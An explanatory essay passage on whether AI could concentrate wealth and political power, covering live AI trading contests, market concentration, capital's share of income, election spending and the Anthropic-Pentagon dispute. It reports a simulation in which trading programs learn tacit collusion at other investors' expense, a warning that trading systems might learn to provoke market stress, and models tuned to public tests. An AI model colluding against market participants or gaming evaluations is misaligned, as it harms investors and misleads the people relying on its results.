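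AI seems to be getting better at explaining why prices move. In *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, Koijen and Levy (2026) built a live test of how well models explain share prices around earnings announcements. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where both work, the best models explained about 17 percent of same-day movements. The usual measure, how far earnings beat analysts' forecasts, explains about 5 percent. Traders can't profit from explaining a movement that has already happened, but faster explanations could help them react before others do. Koijen and Levy also warn that prices adjust as investors adopt AI, which may erase the patterns the AI learned.

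### Contests with real money

The startup Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a series of contests in which AI models trade real money without human help. In the first, in October and November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency contracts for 17 days. All six had the same market data and instructions, and could borrow to bet up to 20 times their own money. Qwen3 Max gained 22 percent and DeepSeek 5 percent, while the other four lost heavily, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). GPT-5 lost the most, 63 percent according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* or 59 percent based on the closing balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

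The next round used contracts tied to US technology stocks. Eight models each traded under four sets of rules for about two weeks, with $10,000 for each set. Six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and the models together lost about a third of the money, according to a Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 achieved the best result when it was given information about its rivals' performance. It made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen, which had won the cryptocurrency round with 43 trades, made 1,418 under the same instructions.

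Rankings change from one contest to another. *Testing AI in the Real World* (HKU Business School, 2026) describes a University of Hong Kong test in which ten models traded mainly currencies at live prices for six weeks from April 2026. Qwen again came out ahead, gaining almost 10 percent, but DeepSeek, second in the cryptocurrency contest, came last, losing 15 percent. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 such contests, and the median model made money in only two.

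These contests are too short to measure skill, and the models lacked much of what professionals have, such as private research and fast access to exchanges. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that the same models should do better inside a top hedge fund. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, also thinks they need far more support, and that nobody can yet hand a language model money and leave it to trade. Nof1 plans a second season in which models can search the web and reason for longer, but it had not begun by late November 2026.

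Large investment firms give AI less freedom, using it to read and summarise while people make the decisions. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Sury, who teaches finance at the University of Texas, describes how Man Group uses AI to draft the reasons for trades and how Bridgewater requires a portfolio manager to approve any trade the AI suggests.

None of this rules out a secret success. A firm with a working strategy would have good reason to hide it, since publicity would attract imitators. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that when AI trading starts to work, "you will not hear about it for a while". Public experiments are therefore better evidence about the models anyone can buy than about the best private systems. Most of these experiments also used models that AI companies have since replaced with stronger ones.

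### Harming markets without beating them

AI traders could do damage long before any of them became dominant, for example by learning to cooperate at other investors' expense. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, 2025) simulates a market where several trading programs have private information about an asset's value and learn by trial and error how much to trade. Each program could earn more if they all held back, because aggressive trading by all of them quickly made the price reflect that information and left little profit.

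The programs learned to trade cautiously, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they couldn't communicate. In calm markets, a sudden price movement showed that one of them had traded too much. The others then traded aggressively for a while, which removed everyone's profit and discouraged any program from trading too much again. In noisier markets, aggressive trades sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the programs stopped trying them. Since they all learned in the same way, they all made the same mistake, which the researchers called "artificial stupidity". In both cases, prices contained less information than they would have with real competition.

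This was a simulation with simple learning programs, so it doesn't show how often this happens on real exchanges. But it raises a difficulty for regulators, because the law on collusion generally requires an agreement between people, and there was none here.

Financial authorities worry more about accidental coordination. In an April 2025 report on AI, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that if many firms rely on a few similar models, they may take similar positions and then all sell at once in a crisis. It also said that a trading system might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The International Monetary Fund warned in October 2024 that AI could make markets more efficient in normal times but more volatile under stress.

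Older automated strategies have already crowded into the same trades. Sury recalls that in the summer of 2025, funds that bet on some shares and against others lost an estimated 4 percent in less than two months while the wider market rose 8 percent. He expects crowding to develop faster among language models. His fear is reasonable, but the contests give a small reason to doubt it, because different models with identical instructions often made very different trades. Crowding is more likely if many firms use the same model than if each uses a different one.

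A crash caused by AI traders would destroy savings and might weaken institutions, as in the accumulating harms that Kasirzadeh and Bales describe, but it wouldn't necessarily make anyone powerful.

### The lead a dominant trader would need

To make its owner dominant through trading, an AI would need large edges in thousands of assets at once, because no single stock can absorb enough money. It would also have to keep finding new edges, since its own trades would use up each one. The best public result so far is a small edge in about 20 stocks a day.

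Rivals would have to fail to find the same edges, probably for years. The headline strategy's profits shrank within three years, and in the worked example a rival who halves the edge removes most of the gain. The owner would also have to hide its trading, which is hard because large orders move the price and US rules require investors to disclose stakes of more than 5 percent in listed companies.

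Keeping its best model secret is particularly expensive for an AI company, because it gives up income from customers that may well exceed its trading profits. But if it sells the model to the public, hedge funds can buy it too and compete away the company's trading advantage. Secrecy could be profitable for a company with a long enough lead, like the Omegas, but such a lead fits a scenario of sudden takeover better than a gradual one.

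Even a secret and superior trader needs other investors to trade with. Its excess returns come at their expense, and those who kept losing would trade less or move their savings into index funds, which hold the whole market. Trading volumes would then fall, and each order would move prices further.

In a more modest and more believable version, a company with a good private forecasting system might make a few billion dollars before others caught up, and could spend the money on computing power or politics. Medallion's owners made more than that. But to become richer than any company today, as the four-step story requires, the owner would need to sell something people wanted to buy.

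## Is AI concentrating wealth in a few companies?

Nvidia, which designs the chips that train and run most leading AI models, has gained the most from selling AI so far. In the three months to 25 October 2026, it took in $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and made a profit of $65.3 billion. At that pace it would take in about $460 billion a year, compared with the $3 trillion a year that Amodei imagined for AI-related companies.

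In the four-step story, AI companies get rich on money that employers used to pay in wages. Most of Nvidia's revenue doesn't come from that source yet. "Hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centres, accounted for $60.1 billion of the quarter's $115.8 billion in revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). They are building ahead of the income they hope AI will bring, and they will buy fewer chips if it doesn't arrive. Whether the wealth lasts depends on who can charge for AI once it replaces workers, and on how long they can keep competitors from undercutting them.

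### Why a few companies might win

Training a leading model requires a large upfront investment, but serving each additional customer costs little. If training costs $10 billion, a company with 100 million subscribers has to recover $100 from each, while a company with 10 million has to recover $1,000. The larger company can charge less, win over its rival's customers and afford a bigger training run next time. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one company can supply it more cheaply than several can.

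In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, with intense competition among weaker models. By the time they published *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), several companies were competing fiercely at the top. Vipra and Korinek thought this might not last, because large companies can spread the cost of computing, data and skilled staff over more customers, and a model trained for programmers can also serve lawyers at little extra cost.

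Korinek and Vipra had two main worries. The first is that a market can "tip", meaning one company's lead attracts customers and money that make the lead bigger. The second is that a company that owns several stages of production, such as cloud computing and models, can favour its own products or hinder rivals that depend on it.

Chips and electricity are also scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. By then OpenAI needed 1.9 gigawatts of electricity, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Even a well-funded newcomer might have to wait for computing capacity, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all short of it in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026). Nvidia has raised its commitments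 to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, which secures parts and factory time that other chip designers also need.

Users can also add to a company's lead. When a programmer accepts one suggestion and rejects another, the company running the model learns which was better. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, get much less of this feedback because customers use the models on their own machines. Nathan Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that training directly on user feedback could help companies with closed models pull ahead.

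The most powerful advantage would be AI that speeds up its owner's research. Before releasing its best model, a company can use it to help design the next one. A lead of a few months might then grow instead of shrinking, as Hadshar's scenario assumes. But rivals have capable models too, so the lead grows only if the leader's research speeds up more than theirs, and AI researchers still need chips to run their experiments.

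### Why nobody has stayed ahead

The top-ranked AI model changed within three weeks in autumn 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 28 October (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026). On 17 November, its ranking had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day, and Artificial Analysis found that it did about as well as Fable 5.2 at coding for half the cost per task. These rankings leave out models that companies haven't released, so a company could be extending its lead privately without the rankings showing it.

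Customers can take advantage of this rivalry because switching is often easy. A business that uses a model over the internet may need to change only a few lines of code to try another. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the price of using models has fallen while the cost of training them has risen. Models that cost 10 percent more to train were only about 4 percent more expensive to use, which suggests that developers spread the extra cost over more users. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) points out that switching gets harder once a company has built its routines around one model.

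Open-weight models put a further limit on prices. Any company with suitable computers can offer one to the public, so nobody can charge much more than the running cost for what it does. How much this limits the leaders depends on how far behind the open models are, and estimates vary:

- Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best one about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one was about six months behind.
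- Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of abilities.
- A chart by yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, shows the gap shrinking from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months in mid-2026.
- *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests. The gap was four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret.

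The last result is a reason to distrust the smaller figures. Developers can train models for public tests, on purpose or by accident, and a model trained this way will look better than it is. Three months is probably too low an estimate for unfamiliar work.

Even a longer lead leaves little time to recover the cost of training. If a company could charge a premium only until open models caught up, it would have to earn about $110 million a day for three months, or about $37 million a day for nine months, to pay for a $10 billion training run. In practice, some customers keep paying the premium after that for convenience and reliability.

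The leading companies escape this pressure by continuing to improve their models. Lambert describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep becoming useful for more valuable tasks, and many people will pay for those. If progress slowed, the imitators would catch up and most of the benefit would go to customers. But open-weight developers also need money for their next models, and if they stopped releasing open models, the leading companies would have more freedom to raise prices.

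### From chips to applications

Regulators often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index. They square each company's percentage share of a market and add up the results. If four companies have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

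Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), while Huxiu's *英伟达，"护城河"遭围攻* (2026) gives it about 90 percent of the market for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do the work. For cloud computing, Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports figures from Synergy Research Group. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) gives shares for business use of models and for coding tools, which probably come from an investor's survey and are less reliable. Squaring only the largest shares gives the lowest value that the index could have:

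| Market | Largest shares | Minimum index |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, by computing power | Nvidia about 60% | 3,600 |
| AI chips, by accelerator market | Nvidia about 90% | 8,100 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | 1,293 |
| Models used by businesses | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% | 2,049 |
| AI coding tools | Anthropic's Claude Code 54% | 2,916 |

The two chip figures probably differ because Google and Amazon make many chips for their own data centres, which add to the world's computing power but not to chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone owns about a quarter of AI computing power, mostly on chips it designed. Both companies now sell their chips to others, and about 150 firms are working on more than 200 designs. In February, Oman Observer's *Amazon and Google Eat Into Nvidia's AI Chip Supremacy*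 (2026) described "small but meaningful dents" in Nvidia's position. But in June, *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nvidia was gaining strength in inference, the running of finished models, where rivals had seen their best chance.

Nvidia's accounts are better evidence than either report. The company kept about $75 of every $100 in sales after the direct cost of what it sold, slightly more than a year earlier and about $20 more than its nearest rival. Competitors have not yet forced its prices down much. Nvidia expects this margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent next quarter, which could be a first sign of competitive pressure or just the cost of launching a new product.

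Cloud computing is less concentrated, and the companies' rankings are changing. Over the year, Amazon lost three percentage points of market share and Google gained three, while the market grew by 55 percent to $168 billion a quarter. SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time. But these figures cover all cloud services, including ordinary websites and databases. Counting only AI chips, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use.

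The market for models, by contrast, has become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates that its concentration index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent, and the Chinese company DeepSeek went from nothing to 13 percent in 18 months. The market is still highly concentrated by the 2023 guidelines, but one company no longer dominates it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, counts how much people use each model and gets an index of only about 1,150. Findings about concentration depend heavily on how researchers define the market and what they count.

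Concentration varies most among applications. *Buy versus Build an LLM* examined a year of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, and found that a few developers dominated translation, programming, and legal and health tasks. Other uses were less concentrated. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so the wider market may be more concentrated than OpenRouter's traffic suggests.

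Looking at each market separately also hides how much the companies depend on each other. Google designs chips, rents out computers, trains models and sells applications. SpaceX competes with Anthropic and Google in models and rents computing power to both. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which counts business ties between companies instead of sales, finds the greatest concentration in computing power and models.

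These ties create the danger that worried Korinek and Vipra. *The Inference Bottleneck* analyses how a company that sells both a model and an application built on it might give rival applications slower or poorer access to the model. The paper found no public evidence that Anthropic had done this by April 2026, but it predicts that the company will be more tempted to if Claude Code's share keeps growing.

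### Share prices, market power and the income of owners

A company's stock market value is a guess about its future. Suppose investors expect a company to make $10 billion a year forever. If they want a 5 percent return, the company is worth $200 billion to them. If they become nervous and want 8 percent, its value falls to $125 billion, even though it hasn't lost any customers.

Something similar happened in October and November 2026, when an index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and limits on building data centres. Midway through the decline, Nvidia announced that its revenue had doubled.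 Shareholders had lost a lot of wealth on paper, but Nvidia could still charge as much for a chip as before.

A long slump could even increase concentration. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Young companies that rely on investors for such sums would struggle to keep up, while Google and Amazon could use profits from their older businesses. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, already expects many of the new cloud companies to have trouble making a profit, and some to merge.

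Market power is a company's ability to keep prices above costs because customers have few alternatives. It is different from share price and size. *Artificial Intelligence* cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a company may have a large market share because it is better or cheaper than its rivals. A model developer can also have a third of the market and still lose money. Lasting high margins are stronger evidence of market power, and Nvidia has them.

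High share prices and market power don't determine how much of a country's income goes to owners of capital as a group. If machines take over more tasks, workers' share of income can fall even when thousands of small firms own the machines and compete fiercely. One company can also be very profitable without changing the national figures much. At its latest rate, Nvidia would earn a profit of about $260 billion a year, which is less than 1 percent of US output, and some of that profit comes from abroad. AI would have to do a large part of the economy's work before owners as a group gained much at workers' expense.

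### If machines did all the work

In *Uneven Growth* (2021), Moll, Rachel and Restrepo argue that automation increases inequality partly by raising the income people get from what they own. In December 2025, Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, took this argument to its extreme in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. The essay starts with the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

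Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past because capital has needed workers, and extra tools are of little use without extra people to use them. As the rich saved and bought more tools, each tool earned less, and workers, who were now scarce relative to tools, earned more. This kept capital's share of income between about 20 and 40 percent in rich countries. Robots that need no workers would end this effect. Each extra robot would stay useful, and the share of income going to owners would rise towards 100 percent.

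How this would affect inequality depends on who owns the capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If all income came from wealth, and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

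Trammell and Patel expect a worse figure, perhaps 0.95, because people own different mixes of assets. Housing makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares at all. The fastest-growing AI companies often stay private, so ordinary savers can't easily invest in them. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

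Differences in returns then compound. If one family has ten times as much wealth as another and earns 10 percent a year while the other earns 7 percent, and both reinvest everything, it will have about 40 times as much after 50 years. Today the poorer family can also work its way up, but in a fully automated economy it couldn't, and poor countries could no longer catch up by putting their workers to better use.

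Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a worldwide tax on capital that rises with wealth. It has to be worldwide because robot factories could move wherever taxes were lowest. But they think redistribution within a democracy could become easier, since governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the forecast and the remedy. He explains that capital's share of income can rise a long way without reaching 100 percent. To reach 100 percent while people's work still has any value, capital would have to keep growing faster than labour without limit. That requires each new machine to earn enough to satisfy savers and cover the value it loses every year. Fast progress makes this harder, because chips soon become obsolete. If AI equipment loses 30 percent of its value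 a year and savers want a 3 percent return, a new machine has to return more than 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist. People stop adding machines if returns drop below that, which might happen when capital receives 70 percent of income.

This is a good reason to doubt that owners would end up with almost everything. But a capital share of 70 percent would still leave workers with only 30 percent of income, about half of what they get now.

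Albrecht objects that savers would respond to the tax by building fewer machines. Workers with fewer machines produce less, so part of the burden would fall on wages. This could be a serious problem during a transition that lasts decades. It matters less at Trammell and Patel's endpoint, where hardly anyone has a wage to lose, although they accept that the tax would slow growth. Albrecht mentions the economist Basil Halperin's suggestion to tax consumption or land instead. In a later note, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat tax on consumption would be more efficient, but it wouldn't stop ownership from becoming concentrated.

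In *Dos Capital*, a reply to the essay, Zvi complains that economic debates about AI often depend on unstated assumptions. One assumption here is that states will keep enforcing property rights, which Kulveit questioned in the exchange with Davidson.

In Trammell and Patel's argument, the people and institutions that gain most are those that are richest when the change comes and then save the most. They could include heirs, foundations and foreign governments, and may not include the people who run AI companies. Competition between AI companies wouldn't prevent this. If open-weight models made AI nearly free, the income would go to people who owned data centres, factories and land. If AI companies kept most of the gains instead, broad share ownership could spread the money widely while a few founders and executives still made the decisions.

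## Can a rich AI company gain power over a government?

In the third step of the scenario, AI companies or the people who run them gain decisive influence over government. They can pay for campaigns and lobbyists, shape what voters read, hire former officials, or become a supplier the state can't do without. Companies in other industries have tried all of these, with very uneven results.

### Money in elections and lobbying

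The best-known evidence that wealth shapes US policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They checked whether the policy changes proposed in 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 happened within four years. The government adopted a change about 45 percent of the time when four in five affluent Americans supported it, compared with about 18 percent when only one in five did. After Gilens and Page adjusted for the views of the affluent and of organised interest groups, the average citizen's views made almost no difference.

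Critics replied that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) used the same data and found that the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the original statistical method tends to underestimate the influence of people with average incomes. The "affluent" in the original study also represent roughly the top tenth of earners, a group that includes far more well-paid professionals than billionaires. The research makes it plausible that US policy leans towards people with money, but it doesn't measure how much influence one company could buy.

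AI companies and investors tried to gain political influence in the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections.

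The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost even though Public First spent more. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The industry spent the most in such a race on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who received $4.8 million in support. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Most of the Republicans whom either camp backed in the closest races also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost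 in South Carolina*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had concluded in October that AI money in politics was not working.

Some of this was bad timing. Groups that favour AI development had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats (Rouhandeh, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, 2026), but Democrats won control of Congress. Many of those Republicans might have lost regardless of their views on AI.

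The cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC Fairshake was the model for the AI networks, did little better. Fairshake advertised 86 wins in 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races where they were already the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to losing candidates.

Earlier research helps explain these failures. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Most voters follow their party. Campaigns persuade more people in primaries and ballot measures, where the party doesn't settle the question. This may be one reason why a proposed wealth tax in California was trailing on the same night that billionaires'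 candidates lost elsewhere (Gioino, 2026, *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*).

AI companies could spend far more than they did, so the midterms don't show what unlimited spending could achieve. At its latest rate of profit, Nvidia earns $79 million in less than three hours, and its profit for one quarter is about four times what all the candidates, parties and outside groups spent on the 2024 US federal elections. A super PAC can also influence politicians without winning many races. White notes that its power in Congress comes largely from lawmakers' fear of becoming a target. Lawmakers have less reason for that fear after the 2026 results.

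Lobbying attracts less attention than elections and costs less. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times its 2023 total, and Meta spent about $24 million. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists mainly help politicians who already agree with them, by supplying research, arguments and draft laws that busy offices can't produce alone. AI companies are well placed to do this because few legislators understand the technology as well as the companies do.

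Anthropic, for example, circulated its own AI bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic publicly supports stronger safeguards but had quietly proposed fairly weak ones, and its influence shrank once other people could read the draft.

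### Control of what people read

A company that runs a chatbot or a social network can reach voters without buying advertisements. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed millions of users a reminder to vote, along with pictures of friends who had already voted. Robert Bond and colleagues, who studied the experiment with the company, estimated that it produced about 340,000 extra votes. There is no evidence that Facebook favoured either party. But a company that showed such a reminder to only one party's supporters could swing a close election, and outsiders might never find out.

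Changing people's opinions is harder. Before the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed instead of their usual one for three months. This changed what they saw but had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Crude attempts to steer a chatbot can also backfire. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed the problem within hours, but a subtler change would be much harder to detect.

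Silvio Berlusconi probably went further than any other modern businessman in turning media ownership into political power. In 1994, while he controlled Italy's three main private television channels, he founded a party and became prime minister within a few months. His coalition collapsed by the end of that year, and he lost elections in 1996 and 2006, though he won again after each defeat. Television helped him win office but didn't protect him from voters, rivals or judges. He also had to become a politician himself, because owning the channels didn't let him govern through somebody else.

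### Staff who change sides

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had hired Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, to advise on national security. Driscoll had left the Pentagon two months earlier. *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes an academic who saw a possible conflict of interest. Such a hire gives a company someone who knows how the Pentagon buys things and whom to call. Officials who hope for a similar job may also treat the company gently while still in government.

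Research on lobbyists suggests that these contacts are valuable but don't last. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had previously worked for a US senator. Their income fell by about 24 percent when that senator left office, so clients had been paying for access to the senator as well as for expertise. US law also bars senior officials from lobbying their old department for at least a year, though they can still advise a company privately.

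People also move from companies into government. In June 2025, under Driscoll, the Army appointed four technology executives, including senior figures from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, as part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve. This gave the government expertise it badly needed and gave the companies colleagues inside one of the world's largest customers. Such exchanges bring the two sides closer, but we can't tell from them which side ends up with more influence.

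### When the state depends on a supplier

A government that runs on one company's AI would find it hard to punish that company. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI companies could disrupt whole countries, much as a national strike would, by cutting off systems that the rest of the economy needs. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, presents this as an extreme but unlikely outcome that depends on competitors being unable to catch up.

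Competitors limit an AI company's leverage over a government. Suppose the best AI is worth $10 billion a year to a defence ministry, the second best is worth $9 billion, and switching costs $2 billion once. If the best supplier leaves, the ministry loses $3 billion in the first year and $1 billion a year after that. If there is no second supplier, it loses $10 billion every year. The company's leverage therefore depends on its lead over competitors and the cost of switching, rather than on the product's total value.

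In 2022, Ukraine relied on Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. It asked Musk to activate coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He refused, and Ukraine had no comparable network to use instead.

The US government had alternatives when it clashed with Anthropic over how it could use Claude. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to agree.

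Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. These details come from the appeals court's opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises.

Each side defended a principle that affects the balance of power between companies and states. The department argued that military software must be available for all lawful purposes. If suppliers could forbid lawful uses, unelected executives would decide part of military policy. But if the government can blacklist a company for insisting on limits, other companies will be afraid to ask for them, even for legal uses that most citizens would reject.

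Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, called one of the designations "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin accepted that the military has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, but ruled that it had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by punishing the company.

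The government won the other case. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for President Trump. The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a security risk under the law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

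Without waiting for the courts, the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers by September, according to Emil Michael, its chief technology official, in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and that some military users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude. He had an obvious interest in saying so during a lawsuit, but it is harder to dispute that the department took only six months to replace a supplier whose software was already deep inside military systems.

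Anthropic lost its leverage because OpenAI, xAI and Google were close behind. The department still depends on commercial AI companies as a group, and it could not have switched so easily if all of them had insisted on the same limits. They would find it difficult to keep insisting on them, since any company that dropped the limits could win the others' contracts.

### Companies that challenged states

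The East India Company, an English trading company founded in 1600, came to govern territory in India. Its army defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and eight years later the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there. It kept collecting them through the famine of 1770, which killed millions of people. By the early 19th century, it had about 200,000 soldiers.

But the company held its trade monopoly by permission of the British state. When it ran short of money and asked for a loan in the early 1770s, Parliament used the request to start regulating it. A government board began to supervise it in 1784, and Parliament later abolished its monopolies. After a major rebellion in 1857, the Crown took over its territories. Britain took 85 years to move from the first regulation to full control, and the people of India had no vote under either the company or the Crown.

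By about 1880, Standard Oil refined roughly 90 percent of American oil. It also paid politicians. Letters published in 1908 revealed payments to Joseph Foraker, a senator from Ohio, and ended his career. The company's market share and political payments didn't prevent the federal government from suing it in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered it split into 34 companies. This broke up the company's market power, but Rockefeller kept his shares in the pieces and became richer than before as their prices rose.

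China's government acted much faster against Ant Group, which ran a payment app with about a billion users. On 24 October 2020, Jack Ma, Ant's controlling shareholder, publicly criticised China's financial regulators and compared its banks to pawnshops. Ten days later, the authorities halted Ant's sale of shares, which would have raised a record $34 billion or more. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. Regulators made Ant restructure, and in 2023 Ma gave up control of it.

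The authorities had a legitimate concern, because Ant arranged enormous numbers of loans while other lenders carried most of the risk. But the case also shows that wealth and popularity give an owner little protection when no independent court can stop the government. The wider campaign against technology companies also frightened investors, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma and other business leaders to a meeting meant to restore confidence.

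### Why an alliance is more likely than corporate rule

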